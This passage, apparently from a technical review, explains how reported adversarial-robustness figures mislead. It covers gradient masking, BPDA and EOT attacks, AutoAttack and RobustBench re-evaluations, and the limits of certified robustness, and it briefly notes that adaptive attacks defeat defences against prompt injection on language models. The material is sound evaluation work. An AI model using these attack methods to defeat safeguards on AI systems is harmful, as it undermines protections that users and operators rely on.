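- **New sources.** The models trained on 11 kinds of text, such as news and subtitles, and were tested on nine others. DistilBERT's perplexity on the new kinds fell from 31.5 to 30.3.

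The last result is weaker evidence for invariance than it looks. Perplexity on the training sources fell much more, from 26.0 to 20.3, although a model that stops relying on unstable correlations should normally do slightly worse there. The control with several heads improved similarly on the training sources, so much of that gain probably comes from averaging the heads.

None of these experiments includes an attacker. The method also seems poorly suited to prompt injection. Following instructions is useful in almost every source of text, so training for invariance wouldn't lead a model to treat it as spurious. To resist an injection, the model has to identify who wrote the instruction, which it won't learn from comparing news with subtitles.

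### What a certificate for text covers

Certified methods need a precise set of allowed changes and a precise definition of a correct output. Text classification can supply both. *CluCERT* (2025) uses a form of randomised smoothing to certify a number d such that no replacement of up to d tokens changes a classifier's answer.

Even a small d covers a huge number of sentences. For a 20-token sentence and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 200 billion ways to replace two tokens. But the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Replacing "good" with "bad" is a single change that should change the answer, while a paraphrase may replace every token and fall outside the certificate. The distance also compares tokens position by position, so inserting one word at the start can count as a change to every token after it.

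*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) uses a different set of perturbations, random rewordings that preserve a prompt's meaning. It finds that these rewordings shift the average output of a model's components in a consistent direction, and it corrects for this shift without retraining. More examples can be certified as robust after the correction. However, the guarantee covers random rewordings, not the worst one an attacker could choose, and the paper leaves long answers to future work.

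Long answers are hard to certify because there is no short list of classes to vote on. Two safe answers to the same question may share hardly any words, and a harmful answer may differ from a safe one by a single detail. A certificate would need a formal definition of harm that a proof could use, whereas the jailbreak experiments use another language model to judge harm. An agent also takes a long series of actions, each of which depends on new text from outside. OpenAI says that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees challenging, and its published evidence consists of attack success rates.

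## How can a reported robustness figure mislead?

Attack success rates and robust accuracies depend on the attacks used in the test, and many published defences scored well because those attacks failed to find perturbations that fool the model.

### Gradient masking

A defence masks gradients when it stops them from leading PGD towards the inputs that fool the model. Those inputs still exist, and an attacker who finds them another way will succeed.

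The scale of a network's scores alone can cause masking. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a score 5 higher than the wrong one. The slope of the cross-entropy loss, which scales the gradient, is then about 0.007. Multiplying both scores by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged, so the network is exactly as vulnerable as before. But the slope shrinks to about 10⁻²¹⁷, which rounds to zero in standard 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient is then zero, so PGD never moves the image from its starting point.

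*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* describes a real case. A CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy still scored 79.67% under a PGD-style attack on the cross-entropy loss, but other attacks brought it down to about 40%. (Its developers had not been misled, and had reported 43.17%.)

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, identified three ways in which a defence's design can cause masking, and a remedy for each:

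- **Shattered gradients** come from operations such as rounding, which have no useful gradient. The attacker runs the network normally, but replaces the operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).
- **Stochastic gradients** come from randomness inside the defence. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT).
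- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from long loops of computation, such as repeatedly cleaning the image. The attacker rewrites the problem so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masked gradients. Masking can also arise in a network that is differentiable throughout. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) traced a severe case to an ordinary convolutional front end.

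### Randomness and attacks that stop too early

Averaging matters when attacking a randomised defence because single gradients are noisy. If randomness makes each gradient value vary with a standard deviation ten times its true size, a single gradient has the right sign 54% of the time, while the average of 100 gradients has the right sign 84% of the time. Huang and colleagues re-tested a 2025 defence that classifies images from a diffusion model's features and uses noise at test time. A simple attack with averaging reduced its accuracy from the 46.0% reported under AutoAttack to 17.3%.

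An attack can also fail because it stops too soon. A k-winners-take-all network keeps the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. By design, tiny changes to the image alter which outputs are largest, so the loss changes abruptly and the gradient is valid only very close to the current point. The designers tested the defence with attacks of 20 to 40 steps and no restarts, and reported 50.0% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

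Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone does far better than that, so adding the defence had reduced robustness. The attack used in training probably also worked poorly because of the jumps in the loss, and so gave the network poor examples to learn from.

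Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, although almost all of the original papers had included an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the specific defence. The defences' designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without changing it enough to suit the new one. One defence, for example, detected attacked images by how their scores changed when it added noise. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, produces unusually confident mistakes, which the detector caught. Tramèr and colleagues instead made each attacked image's scores stable under noise and similar to those of a normal image from another class. The detector then caught none of the attacked images. They conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences.

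### AutoAttack and the public leaderboard

AutoAttack automates as much of the testing as it can. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the previous ones:

1. **APGD with the cross-entropy loss.** APGD is a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress stalls, then continues from the best point so far.
2. **APGD with a different loss,** aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
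3. **FAB,** which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
4. **Square Attack,** a random search that uses only the network's output scores, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

The loss in the second attack fixes the problem of scale. In its basic form it is

loss = −(correct score − best wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the scores are 9 for the correct class, 4 for the runner-up and 1 for the third, the loss is −5/8. Multiplying all three scores by 100 doesn't change it. One network in the original tests kept 89.48% accuracy under the first attack and 0.00% under the second.

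AutoAttack became the common test because it needs no tuning and only moderate computation, and because it exposed many inflated results. On 49 published networks, it found lower accuracy than the original papers reported in every case but one, where its figure was 0.03 points higher. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. Its developers recommend it as a minimal test and don't consider it the ultimate attack.

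RobustBench tests every entry with AutoAttack and lists results from any stronger attacks in a separate column. Its organisers run the evaluation themselves and ask for a public paper and the network's weights. They exclude networks with zero gradients, randomness or an optimisation loop at test time, because no standard test works reliably on them. Croce and colleagues accept that these exclusions may bias the leaderboard, and would lift them if a reliable test appeared.

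Four published defences on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard have robust accuracies of 1.35%, 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00%, although their clean accuracies are between 89% and 94%. The original papers reported robust accuracies of 32.32% for the defence listed at 0.28% and 15.5% for the one listed at 0.26%.

AutoAttack also overestimates the robustness of some networks that satisfy the rules. RobustBench lists a k-winners-take-all network, different from the one that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, with a reported accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, had done much better than the gradient-based attacks. This is a sign of masking, because an attacker who can use gradients should do at least as well as one who can't. Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now warns users when Square Attack lowers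 accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks.

MeanSparse (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which is added to a network after adversarial training, did not trigger that warning. It replaces any internal value within a set threshold of that feature's average with the average itself. If the average is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.2, then 0.4 and 0.6 both become 0.5, while 0.8 passes through unchanged. This is meant to block small variations that carry little information but that an attacker can use. The gradient is zero wherever a value is replaced, so a standard attack has less gradient information to follow. An attack that uses BPDA avoids this problem.

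The table shows RobustBench's records for three networks, each built by adding a component to an existing robust network. The third adds a block based on differential equations, and the attack suited to it reuses perturbations made for the network it was built on.

| Added component | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, suited attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the 2024 record network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
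| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block, on a 2021 network | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each component appeared to add between one and five points, but each network ended up below the original. The drop from 75.28% to 73.10% removed the whole claimed improvement. It was still small compared with the collapses of earlier defences, because most of the robustness came from the underlying adversarial training.

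### A defence that looked convincing in 2024

"Ensemble everything everywhere" claimed high robustness without adversarial training. Its method makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, classifies them from several layers of the network, and combines the layers' scores with a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any one layer. Attacks on the method also produced recognisable features of the target class, as attacks on robust networks often do.

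Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained it with the developers' code and attacked it at 8/255. The third row starts a new attack, and each of the next three rows adds something to it:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
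| Perturbations made on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

None of these techniques was new. The test used only 100 images, so the AutoAttack figures have a margin of error of about ten points, but the fall on CIFAR-10 is five times as large. The developers had reported somewhat higher accuracy for larger models, some of them adversarially trained, but had not released them, so the re-evaluation doesn't establish how robust those models are.

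Attacks can contain errors too. An earlier version of this re-evaluation allowed perturbations up to ten times the limit, and one of the defence's developers found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked images and check them with a separate program.

The problem also affects language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) found that none of the 12 defences it tested withstood strong adaptive attacks.

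### What a certificate leaves out

A valid certificate can't fail this way because it doesn't depend on any attack, but Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates can still mislead people about security.

Cullen and colleagues' first concern is the choice of norm. An l-infinity certificate at 8/255 does not cover an attacker who changes a single value from 0 to 1, about 32 times the limit, or one who rotates the picture. They want researchers to choose a norm that suits the threat and to combine certificates that cover different kinds of change.

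Certified accuracy also doesn't measure the burden of rejecting inputs without a certificate or sending them to a person. If certified accuracy is 65%, about a third of test images have no proof of a correct answer, and a deployed system still has to do something with such inputs. Cullen and colleagues consider a missing certificate the only reliable, usable signal that these methods give, since misclassified and already attacked inputs can be certified too. That signal is still ambiguous, because a certificate may be missing when the input is under attack, when the photograph is unusual, or when the verifier ran out of time.

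A certificate may also help the attacker. If it rules out every successful perturbation shorter than 0.4, an attacker can skip those and try only larger ones. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. Withholding them matters most against attackers who can only submit inputs, because anyone with the weights can compute the certificate.

Finally, a program can contain errors even when the proof behind it is sound, as with the flawed certifier for GloRo. Cullen and colleagues recommend a shared, open codebase with strict checks of code and proofs, like the OpenDP project for data privacy. Research on privacy software had already uncovered attacks that exploit rounding errors in implementations of otherwise correct algorithms.

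They accept the objection that a partial guarantee still improves security, but expect the word "guarantee" to make users complacent about other protections. They also consider the objection that certificates are currently for technical users, and that later work can make them suitable for everyone else. They answer that people without the technical background will still rely on these claims, and may misread them unless researchers state the limits clearly.

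The first reply is stronger than they allow. They predict that users will become complacent but give no evidence of how often this happens, whereas the failure of defences without proofs is well documented. Their objections are good reasons to describe a certificate precisely and keep other protections in place, but those objections don't make an uncertified model safer.

### A checklist for reading a result

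- **Threat model.** Which changes could the attacker make, and did the attacker know the weights? Perturbations borrowed from another network are a weak test. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best of them typically succeed less than half the time.
- **Epsilon.** Is it the usual size for the dataset? AutoAttack left one network with 48.0% accuracy at 4/255 but only 9.9% at 8/255.
- **Clean accuracy.** How does it compare with an ordinary network of the same design? RobustBench doesn't provide these baselines, a gap that *VanillaBench* fills.
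- **Adaptive attack.** Did anyone design an attack for this defence, preferably someone other than its developers? With no limit on the perturbation, accuracy should fall to zero. If it doesn't, the attack is broken.
- **Extra data.** Did the network train on more images than its rivals? RobustBench has a column for extra real data, but mentions generated images only in a note under the title.
- **Number of test images.** Near 50% accuracy, the margin of error is about ten points with 100 images and one point with 10,000.
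- **Tuning.** Did the researchers choose settings on the test set, as is common in certified training, and did the older methods get as much tuning as the new one, as in DomainBed's comparison of IRM with ordinary training?
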